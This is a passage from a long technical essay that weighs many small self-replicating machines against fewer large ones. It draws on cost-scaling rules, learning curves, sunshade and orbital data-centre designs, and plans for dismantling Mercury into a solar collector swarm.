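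In Hall's example the larger machine is faster by a factor of 50 million, the reverse of the cube-root rule. That rule compares machines of the same design at different sizes, while Hall's factory has a different, more specialised design. The size of Hall's advantage is doubtful. With more cautious assumptions, Freitas and Merkle find that specialised mills copy themselves about 40 times as fast as robot arms of the same total mass, though they add that this depends heavily on the assumed conveyor and arm speeds. Drexler's figures were about 3 seconds for mills and 5 for arms. Specialisation probably helps, but nobody can say by how much until somebody builds the machines.

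Hall concludes that machines that float about independently, like bacteria, are probably a poor design, because each must be able to reproduce alone. If they stay attached to a shared framework that brings materials, power and instructions, no single machine has to be able to do everything. The system then needs only fabricators, which make parts smaller than themselves, and assemblers, which join those parts into things larger than themselves. Hall's conclusion fits both the auxons and the lunar factory.

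The commenter who mentioned fruit flies suggested a biological version of the same progression. Small engineered creatures would multiply quickly, then merge and metamorphose into large animals that could build giant factories. This might save months of early growth on Earth, but the creatures would have no food on Mercury.

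## The cost of one large plant against many small ones

A builder whose machines can multiply still has to decide how large to make each one. For more than a century, industry has usually chosen large machines. The average coal-fired generator that American utilities installed grew almost tenfold in the thirty years after 1950, and mining trucks and chemical plants followed the same trend. *Small Modular Infrastructure* (Dahlgren, Göçmen and colleagues, 2013) argues that cheap automation now favours small units in power generation, mining and other basic industries. Klaus Lackner, a co-author, had earlier helped design the auxons, the small robots that tend a desert solar field. *Rescaling Capital* (Dahlgren, 2014), a doctoral thesis, makes the argument at greater length.

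### Why a large plant costs less per unit of output

Engineers often estimate the cost *k* of a plant with capacity *c* from the cost *k*₀ of a similar plant with capacity *c*₀:

*k* = *k*₀ (*c*/*c*₀)ᵅ

The exponent α usually lies between 0.6 and 0.8, so the formula is called the two-thirds rule. With an exponent of two thirds, a plant with eight times the capacity costs four times as much, so each unit of output needs half the investment.

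Dahlgren rejects the usual geometric explanation for economies of scale, which is that a tank twice as long, wide and high holds eight times as much but has only four times the surface, so it needs only four times the steel. This assumes the walls stay equally thick, and they generally can't. The pressure inside a vessel pushes its two halves apart with a force that grows with the area of the cross-section, while only the steel around the rim holds them together. A vessel with doubled dimensions therefore needs walls twice as thick, and eight times the steel for eight times the contents. Gravity adds to the steel needed, because a structure's weight grows with the cube of its width and the cross-section of its legs only with the square, which is also why an elephant has disproportionately thicker bones than a mouse. In orbit the weight no longer matters but the pressure does, so a large pressure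 vessel there still needs as much metal per cubic metre as a small one.

Dahlgren attributes the savings mainly to costs that hardly change with size, such as planning, design and control equipment, and to parts and workers that come only in whole numbers. The geometric explanation still holds where something other than strength determines a wall's thickness, as with insulation or with a tank so small that its walls are already as thin as a factory can make them.

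### Why a long production run makes small units cheap

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer T. P. Wright predicted that the labour needed for the *n*th airframe would fall in proportion to *n* to the power of −1/3. Later studies express the same effect as a learning rate, the percentage fall in unit cost each time the total number produced doubles. With a learning rate *L*, the *n*th unit costs

*k*ₙ = *k*₁ *n*⁻ᵇ, where *b* = −log₂(1 − *L*)

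At a learning rate of 20 per cent, the second unit costs 80 per cent as much as the first, the fourth 64 per cent and the thousandth 11 per cent. The cost of solar panels stayed close to such a curve from 1968 to 1998.

Dahlgren collected 67 published learning rates to test whether they are higher for small technologies. A technology counted as small if one unit served fewer than 100 consumers and as large if it served more than 10,000. The 41 small ones, from refrigerators to memory chips, had an average rate of 20.5 per cent. The 26 large ones, mostly power stations and fuel plants, averaged 10.8 per cent. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the two groups differ in more than size. Nearly all the small technologies are consumer goods or parts of them. They are made in factories by the million, and their buyers do the work of running them. The sample contains no small digging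 or refining machines.

Lackner's comparison of a car engine with a power station's generating unit shows how large the effect might be. Both turn fuel into mechanical work at similar efficiencies, but the engine costs about $10 per kilowatt and the power station about $1,000. Much of that hundredfold gap is due to the power station's longer life. If the engine runs for 5,000 hours over its lifetime and the power station for 200,000, the power station costs only two and a half times as much to build per kilowatt-hour produced.

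### A thousand small plants against one

The two rules allow a direct comparison. Suppose a small plant costs 1, and a builder needs a thousand times its capacity. By the two-thirds rule, a single large plant costs 1,000 to the power of 2/3, which is 100. For *N* small plants, adding up the learning curve gives approximately

*K* = *N*¹⁻ᵇ / (1 − *b*)

which comes to 160 for a thousand plants at a learning rate of 20 per cent. Without any learning they would cost 1,000, so repetition removes most of the large plant's advantage but not quite all of it.

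The answer is sensitive to both parameters. At an exponent of 0.6 the large plant costs 63, and at 0.8 it costs 251.

| Learning rate | Cost of the thousandth small plant | Cost of all 1,000 | Small plants are cheaper if α exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 | 413 | 0.87 |
| 15% | 0.20 | 259 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.11 | 160 | 0.73 |
| 25% | 0.06 | 97 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.03 | 59 | 0.59 |

At an exponent of two thirds, the small plants are cheaper once the learning rate reaches about 25 per cent. In Dahlgren's sample, 14 of the 41 small technologies had learning rates at least that high. Either option can therefore be cheaper within the normal range of both parameters, which fits the conclusion of Dahlgren and colleagues that learning generally matches the savings from size.

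The example understates the case for small plants in one respect, because it stops after a single large one. Dismantling a planet would take a great many plants of either kind, and large plants also get cheaper with repetition, though more slowly. If the learning rate is 10.8 per cent for large plants and 20 per cent for small ones, nine large plants cost slightly more than the 9,000 small ones that would replace them. The small plants that would replace a thousand large ones cost less than half as much in total.

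Spare capacity can also reverse the result. Dahlgren points out that a large unit needs more backup for the same reliability. Suppose that every plant, large or small, works 95 per cent of the time and that failures are independent. Two large plants guarantee the output of one 99.75 per cent of the time and cost 189, allowing for learning on the second. A thousand small plants need only about 74 spares for the same guarantee, and the whole set costs 168. The advantage disappears if a shared fault, such as a bad software update, stops all the small plants at once.

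Neither formula holds at every scale. A thousandth of Mercury's mass would make 660 trillion 500-ton machines, and at a learning rate of 20 per cent, the last would cost about a sixty-thousandth as much as the first. But no machine can cost less than the energy and material that go into it, so the curve must flatten long before then. The two-thirds rule has a similar limit, because at some size a structure can't carry its own weight.

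### What the running costs of power stations show

To see whether larger plants are cheaper to run as well as to build, Dahlgren used records that American power companies filed for 2010, covering about a quarter of the country's generating capacity. He estimated how operating cost per kilowatt-hour varied with generator size, holding fuel price, efficiency, age and share of time in use constant.

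Dahlgren and colleagues found that doubling the size of a coal-fired generator was associated with a 4 per cent lower operating cost. The figure was about 6 per cent for combined-cycle plants, which use the exhaust heat of a gas turbine to make steam, and 13 per cent for simple gas turbines. Nuclear plants showed no clear effect. Labour explained most of the savings. Each doubling cut labour cost per kilowatt-hour by about a quarter in coal plants and two fifths in combined-cycle plants, because a large machine needs hardly any more operators than a small one. Excluding labour costs, the advantage of size disappeared or was too small to distinguish from chance. They conclude that low-cost automation can eliminate the main operating advantage of large units.

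However, Dahlgren held efficiency constant, which left out any saving that large generators make by burning less fuel. In his figures, doubling the size went with about 3.5 per cent higher efficiency in coal plants and 6 per cent in combined-cycle plants. That would matter to a builder that employs no workers and mainly needs energy to run its machines. The data are also little guide to very small machines, since they come from generators of many megawatts, and the labour estimate failed for gas turbines because many were listed with no staff. The study is good evidence that labour was an important reason to build large power stations, but weaker evidence that it was the only one.

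### Small technologies and the large factories that make them

Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020), in *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization*, compared energy technologies from light fittings to nuclear plants. They call small, cheap, repeatable units "granular" and large, indivisible ones "lumpy". Granular technologies spread through markets faster, fell in cost faster with experience, had fewer parts and wore out sooner. Among 350 electricity projects, cost overruns tended to rise with size for hydroelectric, nuclear and thermal plants but to fall with size for wind and solar farms, which repeat a standard unit.

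Some of these relationships are weak. Unit cost explained only 22 per cent of the variation in how fast technologies spread, and unit size explained a third of the variation in learning rates. Learning rates are also hard to interpret, because the usual measure mixes the benefit of making more units with the benefit of making bigger ones. Healey separated the two and found substantially lower learning rates for several energy supply technologies. Wilson and colleagues made the same correction and found that small technologies still had higher learning rates.

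They also found that the two kinds of saving suit different technologies. Bigger plants account for almost three quarters of the fall in the cost of American coal power between 1908 and 1970. Tenfold increases in factory output account for more than a third of the fall in the cost of solar modules between 2001 and 2012, so the cheap small units came from increasingly large factories. In the lunar factory NASA designed in 1980, a 7-ton chip plant similarly supplies much lighter robots.

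Wilson and colleagues found no granular substitute for long-haul aircraft or for making steel and cement. They add that large numbers of interacting units are hard to coordinate, and that short-lived units can create a lot of waste. A planetary builder would have to recycle its worn-out machines or lose their material.

Large units can also be built in series. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) reports that South Korea and China lowered the cost of large reactors by standardising the design and building them at a steady pace, while one-off projects such as Vogtle in the United States and Flamanville-3 in France ran far over budget. Some of the advantage credited to small units therefore comes from repetition, which a builder with a whole planet to process could achieve with units of any size.

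### What would change for a superintelligence

A superintelligence with plenty of robots would pay no wages, which removes the main operating advantage Dahlgren found for large plants. If a robot costs little to make and runs without a human supervisor, a thousand small plants don't each need a crew. The robots would still need energy, spare parts and time.

Abundant intelligence also affects both rules for building costs. Much of a learning curve comes from people discovering better ways to make something. If a superintelligence got a design right the first time, it would gain little from the thousandth copy. A thousand small plants would then cost a thousand times as much as one, while a single large plant would cost only a hundred times as much, a tenth of the total for the small ones. But that calculation assumes the two-thirds rule, which depends partly on the costs of planning, design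 and labour, and those would also fall for a superintelligence. If the exponent rose from 0.67 to 0.9, the large plant would cost 501 times as much as a small one, and its advantage would shrink to a factor of two. If only materials counted, Dahlgren's mechanics would put the exponent near one, and neither choice would have a general advantage. Such a builder would therefore have to compare the physics of each task, because today's cost data can't settle the question.

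However intelligent a designer is, it can learn some things only by running its machines. Turyshev (2026), in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, calculates how long spacecraft must run to show that they rarely fail. If no failure occurs in *E* machine-years, the annual failure rate is below about 3/*E* with 95 per cent confidence. Showing that fewer than one machine in a hundred fails each year therefore takes about 300 machine-years without a failure. A thousand small machines would accumulate that in under four months, while a single large one would need 300 years. Testing parts separately can shorten the wait, but it may miss faults that appear only when the parts work together. A builder unsure of its first design has a reason to try many small copies before it makes a large one.

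Small units have another advantage in timing, because resources tied up in construction can't contribute to growth. Suppose an industry doubles every two weeks, roughly the pace of Binder's solar designs, and a large plant needs a tenth of the resources that the equivalent small units need, but needs them all at the start. If the large plant takes 3.3 doubling times longer to begin work, or about seven weeks, the delay cancels the whole saving, because the same resources could have multiplied tenfold in that time. Large plants become more attractive as growth slows, so a builder might start with small units and switch to large ones near the end, provided the large ones still had time to make up for the resources used to build them.

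In Dahlgren's simple model, a large plant has to ship its product farther than a small one because it serves a wider area. If building costs are about equal at every size, lower transport costs favour many small, scattered plants. Rock lies everywhere on Mercury, so moving it to a central refinery would be unnecessary unless the refinery had to be large.

### Functions with a minimum size

Stopping radiation takes the same thickness of shielding for a small machine as for a large one. If that thickness is a metre on every side, a spherical room 10 metres in radius needs shielding equal to a third of its own volume. A room 1 metre in radius needs seven times its volume, and one 10 centimetres in radius needs 1,330 times. Small machines can avoid much of this shielding by using radiation-tolerant electronics or by working behind a shared shield.

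A smaller furnace has more wall area for each kilogram it holds, so with the same insulation, a furnace half as wide loses about twice as much heat per kilogram. Dahlgren gives hot and cold storage as examples of processes that favour large units, along with moving fluids through pipes, because wide pipes lose less energy to friction. Electronic switches work better small, because a smaller switch wastes less energy each time it changes state.

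A fission reactor has a physical minimum size, because neutrons escape through its surface and in too small a reactor too many escape to keep the chain reaction going. A bare sphere of pure uranium-235 has to weigh around 50 kilograms. Power reactors are much larger, partly because their shielding and the access space for workers do not shrink in line with output. Alva Energy's *Nuclear Engineering and Design publishes Alva's research on the construction economics* compares two American designs, the AP600 and the larger AP1000. In the company's model, the AP1000 costs 11 per cent more to build and produces almost 80 per cent more power. Over that narrow range, cost rises with output to the power of only about 0.18, which favours large plants far more strongly than the two-thirds rule does. Robots would not need the access space, but they would still need the shielding if they contained ordinary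 electronics.

A mass driver has a minimum length, set by the acceleration its load can withstand. At a thousand times the Earth's gravity, it needs more than 900 metres of track to bring a load to Mercury's escape speed, whether the load weighs a gram or a ton. A tougher load could use a shorter track, but no mouse-sized machine could launch material alone.

These limits apply to particular tasks, not to a whole industry. A small digger can supply a large furnace, and a large reactor can power thousands of small robots. But the limits rule out a design in which every tiny probe does everything for itself.

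### Sunshades between the Earth and the Sun

Engineers have designed sunshades to cool the Earth using either very large units or very small ones. A sunshade would block or deflect a little under 2 per cent of the sunlight that would otherwise reach the Earth. It would sit about 1.5 million kilometres from the Earth towards the Sun, near the point where an object can keep pace with the Earth in its orbit. Sunlight pushes a shade away from the Sun and has more effect on a lighter one, so a very light shade has to sit closer to the Sun to stay in balance. There it must be larger to cast the same shadow.

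James Early's *Space-Based Solar Shield to Offset Greenhouse Effect* (1989) describes a single sheet of glass made from lunar rock, 2,000 kilometres across and about a hundredth of a millimetre thick. Such a sheet would weigh roughly 80 million tons. Roger Angel's *Feasibility of Cooling the Earth with a Cloud of Small Spacecraft* (2006) instead proposes some 20 trillion flyers, each about 60 centimetres across and weighing a gram, for a total of about 20 million tons. István Szapudi's *Solar Radiation Management with a Tethered Sun Shield* (2023) returns to one large shield, tethered to a counterweight on its sunward side that balances the pressure of sunlight. The whole system weighs about 3.5 million tons, but only 35,000 tons of that is the shield, and the counterweight could be lunar dust or asteroid rock.

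| Design | Form | Total mass |
|---|---|---|
| Early, 1989 | One glass sheet | About 80 million tons |
| Angel, 2006 | About 20 trillion flyers | About 20 million tons |
| Szapudi, 2023 | One shield with a counterweight | About 3.5 million tons |

The lightest and the heaviest designs both use a single shield, so the number of units doesn't explain the difference in mass. Angel saved mass mainly by using a thinner optical film. His flyers weigh about 4 grams per square metre, including their other parts, compared with 25 for Early's glass. Szapudi made most of the remaining savings by using the counterweight to balance the shield. His shield would have to weigh about 13 milligrams per square metre or less, and nobody can make millions of square kilometres of film that light.

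Angel chose small flyers because workers could finish each one on the ground and electromagnetic launchers could send them up in stacks of 800,000, so nobody would have to build or unfold anything in space. But every flyer needs its own steering and control, and if each lasted 50 years, the cloud would need about 13,000 new flyers every second to replace the old ones. A builder already working in space would have less reason to avoid construction there, since it could make a wide sheet where it was needed. It could also divide Szapudi's shield into many smaller ones, each with a tether and a counterweight, until the tethers became too thin to make.

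All three are still designs on paper. They show that units of very different sizes can do the same job, and that better optics or a better balance can save more material than changing the number of units.

### AI data centres in orbit

Companies planning orbital data centres now face the same choice. These are groups of computers in space that run on sunlight and shed their heat by radiation. Google announced Project Suncatcher in November 2025, with a paper describing a cluster of 81 satellites flying 100 to 200 metres apart. It planned to launch two prototypes with the satellite operator Planet by early 2027. Early in 2026 SpaceX asked the American communications regulator for permission to operate up to a million data-centre satellites, and in June it unveiled the first model, AI1. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) gives AI1's solar wingspan as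 about 70 metres and its average computing power as about 120 kilowatts. A million of these satellites would provide about 120 gigawatts.

The start-up Starcloud's white paper *Why We Should Train AI in Space* (2024) instead proposed a 5-gigawatt data centre with solar panels and radiators 4 kilometres on a side. The company's first satellite, launched in November 2025, weighed about 60 kilograms and carried one advanced AI chip. Starcloud has since applied to operate 88,000 satellites, as *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* notes, and the rocket company Blue Origin has applied for 51,600. The applications don't commit either company to building them, and Starcloud may still want its large structure later, but for now all of these companies plan to start with separate satellites. China's Three-Body Computing Constellation already has twelve satellites in operation and has run an AI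 model on them.

The main technical argument for a large structure is easier communication between chips. Training a large AI model divides one job among thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results, while answering a user's question takes only a few chips. Parrack and Moorhouse (2026), in *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, expect limited bandwidth between satellites to restrict orbital data centres to answering questions, at least early on. Google's tight formation is one response to this limit, because a laser beam spreads less over a short distance and delivers more of its power to the receiver. A single large structure could connect its chips with cables instead.

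Separate satellites also duplicate equipment. A reader of *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* objected that spreading a gigawatt over thousands of small satellites means buying thousands of sets of engines, guidance systems, communication links and batteries. In *Orbital Data Centers*, Turyshev (2026) estimates that a one-megawatt system needs about 29 kilograms of solar panels, batteries and radiators per kilowatt of computing, or 34 to 59 kilograms with the rest of the spacecraft equipment included. The mass of the panels, batteries and radiators grows roughly in line with power, so merging satellites can reduce only the mass of the other equipment, which is about 15 to 50 percent of the total.

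The case for dividing the system is that a failure then takes away less of it. A gigawatt needs 100,000 satellites of 10 kilowatts or 100 satellites of 10 megawatts. Losing one removes a thousandth of a per cent of the capacity in the first case and a full per cent in the second. Turyshev's later paper on maintenance balances the two costs in a simple formula. If *p* is the power of one satellite, the cost that depends on its size is

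*J* = *a*/*p* + *bp*

The first term represents duplicated equipment and shrinks as satellites get bigger, and the second is the reserve needed to cover the loss of one satellite. The sum is smallest at *p* = √(*a*/*b*), and because *b* falls as the whole system grows, the best satellite size rises with the square root of total power. If 100-kilowatt satellites suit a one-megawatt system, as Turyshev suggests, a one-gigawatt system would need about 316 satellites of 3.2 megawatts each. Under this formula, a growing system should have more and larger satellites. Turyshev warns that the result is not the best choice in every case, since launch vehicles, robot reach and failure rates also matter.

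Hardware is easier to repair when it is grouped together. Parrack and Moorhouse assume that nothing is repaired, and estimate that dead chips would require about 38 per cent more supporting hardware over five years. Turyshev instead assumes a cluster with service robots, which would carry out around 400 standard jobs a year for each megawatt. At one megawatt, this work would take less than a fifth of one robot's time on average, but the cluster would still need three or four robots so that one breakdown didn't stop all maintenance. At a gigawatt, the average work would occupy 160 to 200 robots, and a margin for busy periods and breakdowns would raise the number to between 229 and 333, before any further reserve. That margin is much smaller in proportion to the work than at one megawatt. Widely separated satellites would have to go without repair, or use fuel to move robots and parts between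 them.

Other designers combine large structures with small working parts. Bargatin, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers*, string computing nodes and solar panels along a tether to provide 2 to 20 megawatts. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes panels that each hold about a kilowatt of computing, with chips spread between the solar cells and the radiator. Electricity travels only a short distance to the chips, and heat only a short distance to the radiator.

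The companies' preference for separate satellites is weak evidence about what a planetary builder would choose, because their satellites must fit inside a rocket, start earning money soon and work without a construction crew in orbit. A superintelligence with factories in space would face none of those restrictions, but it would still have to limit the damage from a single failure. For systems of 100 megawatts or more, Turyshev suggests larger structures that robots can service, each divided into many 100-kilowatt sections with separate power and cooling.

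## A worked proposal for dismantling Mercury

Armstrong and Sandberg give a timetable for dismantling Mercury. The 2013 preprint of *Eternity in six hours* describes the plan in full, and the published article shortens it to a paragraph. Machines on Mercury mine rock and launch it into space, for instance with mass drivers. Factories in orbit turn the rock into solar collectors, which circle the Sun at about Mercury's distance and beam power back to the planet to drive more mining.

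The timetable depends on five assumptions:

1. Work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface.
2. A third of the sunlight that hits a collector reaches Mercury as usable power.
3. A tenth of that power lifts material off the planet. The rest breaks chemical bonds, processes material or goes to waste.
4. Each load of rock takes five years to become a working collector in the right orbit.
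5. Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.

On these assumptions Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass leaves in the last four years.

### How the loop speeds up

Sunlight at Mercury's distance delivers about 9,000 watts per square metre, so the first square kilometre of collectors receives 9 gigawatts. The collectors turn 3 gigawatts of that into usable power, of which 300 megawatts go into lifting material. Lifting each kilogram takes 9 megajoules, so the array can launch 33 kilograms a second, or about a million tons a year. Armstrong and Sandberg spread half of Mercury's mass over a sphere as wide as its orbit, which allows 3.92 kilograms for each square metre of collector. A year's launches from the first array therefore supply about 135 square kilometres of new collectors.

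None of these starts working until the sixth year. The working area is about 670 square kilometres after ten years, 230,000 after fifteen and 50 million after twenty, the last equal to two thirds of Mercury's surface. Power rises in five-year steps at first, but the growth gradually becomes smooth.

A short equation describes the process:

*A*′(*t*) = *gA*(*t* − τ)

Here *A* is the working area, *A*′ the rate at which it grows, and τ the delay between launching rock and switching on the collector. The constant *g* is the new area that each unit of working area pays for in a year, about 135 times its own. Growth settles at a steady rate λ, which satisfies

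λ = *g* exp(−λτ)

With a five-year delay, the working collector area doubles every eight and a half months. The doubling time is much shorter than the delay because each collector supplies enough energy to build hundreds of others before the first of them starts work.

Solving the equation for the whole planet, with gravity weakening as Mercury shrinks, gives about 35 years. Armstrong and Sandberg print no equations for this part, so the reason for the four-year difference from their figure is unclear. The pattern matches theirs, with nearly 99 per cent of the mass leaving in the last four years. When the last rock leaves, less than half a per cent of the planned collectors are working, and the material for the others is still being processed or in transit. The swarm is complete five years later, about 40 years after the start.

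| Delay from rock to working collector | Doubling time | Time to dismantle Mercury |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 days | 100 days |
| 1 month | 12 days | 20 months |
| 1 year | 10 weeks | 10 years |
| 5 years | 8.5 months | 35 years |
| 10 years | 15 months | 62 years |

The other assumptions matter less. If only a hundredth of the power went into lifting instead of a tenth, the job would take 59 years. A delay ten times as long would stretch it to about 240 years. Starting with a thousand square kilometres of panels would save only seven years. Armstrong and Sandberg leave out that panels on the surface would be in darkness half the time, but correcting for that adds only about a year. They conclude that the details are not very important as long as the feedback works, which is true of the starting array and the efficiencies but not of the delay.

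Sandberg worked through the case with no delay in a blog post of January 2016, which appears on the page *What kinds of grand futures are there?*. If energy is the only limit, the time to completion is

*t* = (*x*/*k*) ln(*A*_D/*A*₀)

where *x* is the energy needed to make a square metre of collector, *k* the power it then supplies, *A*₀ the starting area and *A*_D the finished area. Sandberg takes the material from the Earth, which has much stronger gravity than Mercury, and assumes one kilogram per square metre. Even so, the answer is 78 days. Sandberg adds that moving material across a distance like that between the Earth and the Sun naturally takes about a year, and that the Mercury plan took decades because it assumed a slow transport system.

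Other estimates differ mostly in how they treat this delay. Armstrong and Sandberg drew on an unpublished analysis by Robert Bradbury, who had considered dismantling times close to the energy limit. In *Planetary Dismantlement*, Bradbury (1999) answered doubts about an estimate of 11 days for Mercury. The educational channel Kurzgesagt counted about 60 doublings and suggested that dismantling could take a decade if each collector took a month to build. That allows two months per doubling, which is slow compared with the Mercury plan, where a collector supplies enough energy to build eleven more in its first month.

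### How large each part would be

Armstrong and Sandberg specify the total area of the collectors but not the size of any single machine. Some of the missing figures can be calculated from physics.

| Part | What the plan specifies | What follows from the physics |
|---|---|---|
| Collectors | Very large, light mirrors with a total area of 4.2 × 10²² square metres | 42 quadrillion units of one square kilometre, or 42 billion of a million square kilometres |
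| Power transmitters and receivers | Power beamed back to Mercury | A green laser needs an opening about 130 metres wide to hit a receiver one kilometre wide |
| Mass drivers | One possible way to launch | At a thousand times the Earth's gravity, over 900 metres of track each |
| Mines and factories | Full automation | Capacity that doubles every eight and a half months |

The lightest design in *Eternity in six hours* pairs very large mirrors with heat engines or solar cells at their focal points. The mirrors would probably be film a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a network of stiffer struts. If the film were iron, it would weigh about 8 grams per square metre, a five-hundredth of the mass the plan allows. The struts and engines could therefore weigh hundreds of times as much as the film, or the builder could leave most of Mercury intact.

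In the plan, collectors convert sunlight to electricity or microwaves before sending the power to Mercury, as one of the paper's authors, almost certainly Sandberg, explained in a later forum discussion. Focused sunlight can never be brighter than the Sun's surface, so mirrors alone could deliver at most about 5 × 10²¹ watts to the whole planet. Near the end, the plan needs over a hundred times as much. Each group of mirrors therefore needs an engine and a transmitter. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, by thequantummilkman, raises the separate question of whether machinery on Mercury could survive so much power without melting.

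A transmitter has a minimum size because a beam spreads as it travels. At a distance *L*, a beam of wavelength λ from an opening of width *D* makes a spot about

*w* = 2.44 λ*L*/*D*

wide. Bradbury suggested diode lasers at 520 nanometres, which is green light. Over 100 million kilometres, a typical distance across the swarm, such a laser needs an opening about 130 metres wide to keep its spot within a kilometre. Microwaves with a wavelength of 10 centimetres would need one 24,000 kilometres wide. With microwaves, the receiver would have to cover much of the planet, and even then each transmitter would be about 5 kilometres wide. Small collectors could share a transmitter, but a fleet of mouse-sized ones could not each beam power home.

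The mines and mass drivers are the least developed part of the plan. One modest launcher could handle the first 33 kilograms a second. By the end, material has to leave the planet about 300 trillion times as fast, and Armstrong and Sandberg don't say whether this means more launchers or bigger ones. They rely on their general assumption of full automation. Growth on that scale takes 48 doublings. If the mines and launchers doubled once a year, as NASA's lunar factory was meant to, this would take 48 years and delay the whole plan. An industry that doubled every few weeks, like Binder's solar designs, would keep up easily.

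### Foil that hangs on sunlight

In the same forum reply, the author now favoured much lighter foil collectors, a kind of "statite" (a satellite that sunlight holds in place so that it needn't orbit). The author also preferred heat engines to solar cells, because heat engines can use the whole spectrum. The attribution to Sandberg fits the 2016 blog post, where he reports a conversation with Eric Drexler about the same idea.

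Drexler had objected that one kilogram per square metre was an arbitrary figure, and pointed to a more natural one. The push of sunlight and the pull of gravity both weaken with the square of the distance, so they balance at the same mass per square metre everywhere:

ρ = *E* / (4π*cGM*)

where *E* is the Sun's power output, *c* the speed of light, *G* the gravitational constant and *M* the Sun's mass. The result is about 0.78 grams per square metre for a sheet that absorbs the light. A perfect mirror facing the Sun gets twice the push and could weigh twice as much. Anything heavier has to orbit, and anything lighter blows away unless a cable or an extra weight holds it.

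At 0.78 grams per square metre, a full sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun would take about 3 × 10¹⁹ kilograms, a ten-thousandth of the planet's mass. A sphere at the Earth's distance would take about 2 × 10²⁰ kilograms, less than a quarter of the mass of Ceres, the largest asteroid. The forum reply concluded that Mercury would not need to be dismantled, since the biggest asteroids would provide enough material.

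Cutting the mass of the collectors 5,000-fold would shorten construction by only about 60%. If they weighed 0.78 grams per square metre but each still took five years to make and place, the equation above gives a complete swarm after about 16 years instead of 40. The foil would also be hard to make. An iron sheet of that weight would be only a ten-thousandth of a millimetre thick, a tenth of the thickness of the film in the original plan, with no mass left for struts or steering.

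The balance sets a sheet's mass per square metre, not its area, so it favours neither small collectors nor large ones. The reply's author still found it difficult to schedule how many machines of each kind to build at each stage. The plan leaves that problem open, including the choice between small and large machines.

### Spinning a planet apart

Freeman Dyson, the physicist for whom the Dyson swarm is named, had proposed a very different method in *The Search for Extraterrestrial Technology* (1966). In a 1998 interview for Web of Stories' *The Dyson sphere*, he explained that a builder could treat a planet as part of a homopolar generator, a machine in which a conductor turns in a magnetic field. The builder would spin the planet faster and faster until its equator flew off. Dyson added that he wasn't recommending this, only showing that the laws of physics allow it.

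In *Xenology*, Freitas (1979) describes a net of electrical windings that runs round the planet along its lines of latitude. Current in the windings produces a magnetic field, and a stream of orbiting generators crosses it. As in any dynamo, making electricity produces drag on each generator, and the opposite force turns the planet. Each pass transfers some of the generator's orbital momentum to the planet's spin.

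Material at the equator of a planet like the Earth is ready to lift off when the planet rotates once in about 100 minutes. Mercury, which now takes 59 days to rotate, would have to do so in about 85 minutes. Spinning it up to that rate takes around 5 × 10²⁹ joules, a little over a quarter of its binding energy. Freitas's figure for spinning up the Earth, 4 × 10³⁰ joules, is about ten times too low for a body with the Earth's mass and size. Once material starts to leave, the builder has to keep adding spin until the planet is gone.

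Armagh Planetarium's *Whatever happened to Dyson spheres* gives the duration as tens of thousands of years and the target as a planet like Jupiter, but the rotation period that Freitas quotes from Dyson is for a planet the size of the Earth. The power needed differs greatly between the two. Freitas puts the energy to disrupt the Earth at about 2 × 10³² joules and Jupiter at 2 × 10³⁶. Spread over 30,000 years, that is 2 × 10²⁰ watts for the Earth, over a thousand times the sunlight that falls on it, and 2 × 10²⁴ watts for Jupiter, half a per cent of the Sun's output.

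The size of the machines explains little of why Dyson's scheme looks a thousand times slower than Armstrong and Sandberg's. Dyson's scheme takes the Earth apart in 30,000 years, and the same steady power would supply Mercury's binding energy in about 270. Most of the remaining gap arises because Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors keep adding to their power supply until it reaches about 6 × 10²³ watts.

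Gas giants would be slow to dismantle by any method. Carrigan (2008), in *IRAS-based Whole-Sky Upper Limit on Dyson Spheres*, cites Dyson's estimate that dismantling and rearranging Jupiter would use 800 years of the Sun's entire output. Since a builder would have little power at first, Carrigan thinks the work would probably take much longer than a thousand years. Another of Sandberg's blog posts, *Likely not even a microDyson*, suggests a few centuries. By Freitas's figure, dismantling Jupiter would use about 170 years of the Sun's entire output, so Sandberg's estimate is possible only if the builder already has most of a swarm.

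The scheme also still involves large numbers, because the passing generators have to supply the planet's spin. If each generator slows by 10 kilometres a second at an average distance of 5,000 kilometres from Mercury's axis (both figures are arbitrary), the generators that pass before lift-off would have a combined mass of about 5 per cent of Mercury's. That total counts a generator again each time it returns, which it could do many times. If each generator had a mass of a million tons and the work took 30,000 years, nearly 20 would have to pass every second.

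The planet-sized winding replaces the excavators and mass drivers, which is an advantage for a large system. It doesn't replace the refineries or the collector factories, because the rock that flies off the equator is unsorted. The whole winding also has to work before it removes any rock, while a single mass driver can start launching immediately.

### Simple mirrors and a central base

Dyson's plan uses enormous equipment at the planet. A third proposal keeps the satellites as simple as possible and the complicated equipment on the ground. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (Smith 2021), written when Smith was an undergraduate at the University of Edinburgh, proposes building over 5.5 billion satellites on Mars and using electromagnetic accelerators to launch them into orbit around it. Smith's modest target is for the swarm to match humanity's 2019 power use within fifty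 years. That is about 18 terawatts, or roughly a twenty-trillionth of the Sun's output.

Smith compares satellites that carry solar cells with satellites that are only mirrors. Solar cells need very pure silicon, and making it takes carbon, an inert atmosphere and traces of boron and phosphorus, most of which are hard to get on Mars. A mirror needs only a thin sheet of iron, aluminium or magnesium, coated with layers of titanium dioxide and silicon dioxide, all of which are available in the Martian crust. The mirrors direct sunlight to stations on the surface, where solar cells or heat engines convert about 21 per cent of it into electricity.

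The division of labour would let a builder bring the stations' most difficult parts from Earth, because there are few stations, whereas the 5.5 billion satellites have to use local materials. Better engines at the stations would also raise the output of the whole swarm without any change to the satellites. The mirrors are less simple than their name suggests, though, because each needs a curved main mirror, a second mirror, a lens to narrow the beam, a small thruster and a battery, and it has to keep turning to face a station.

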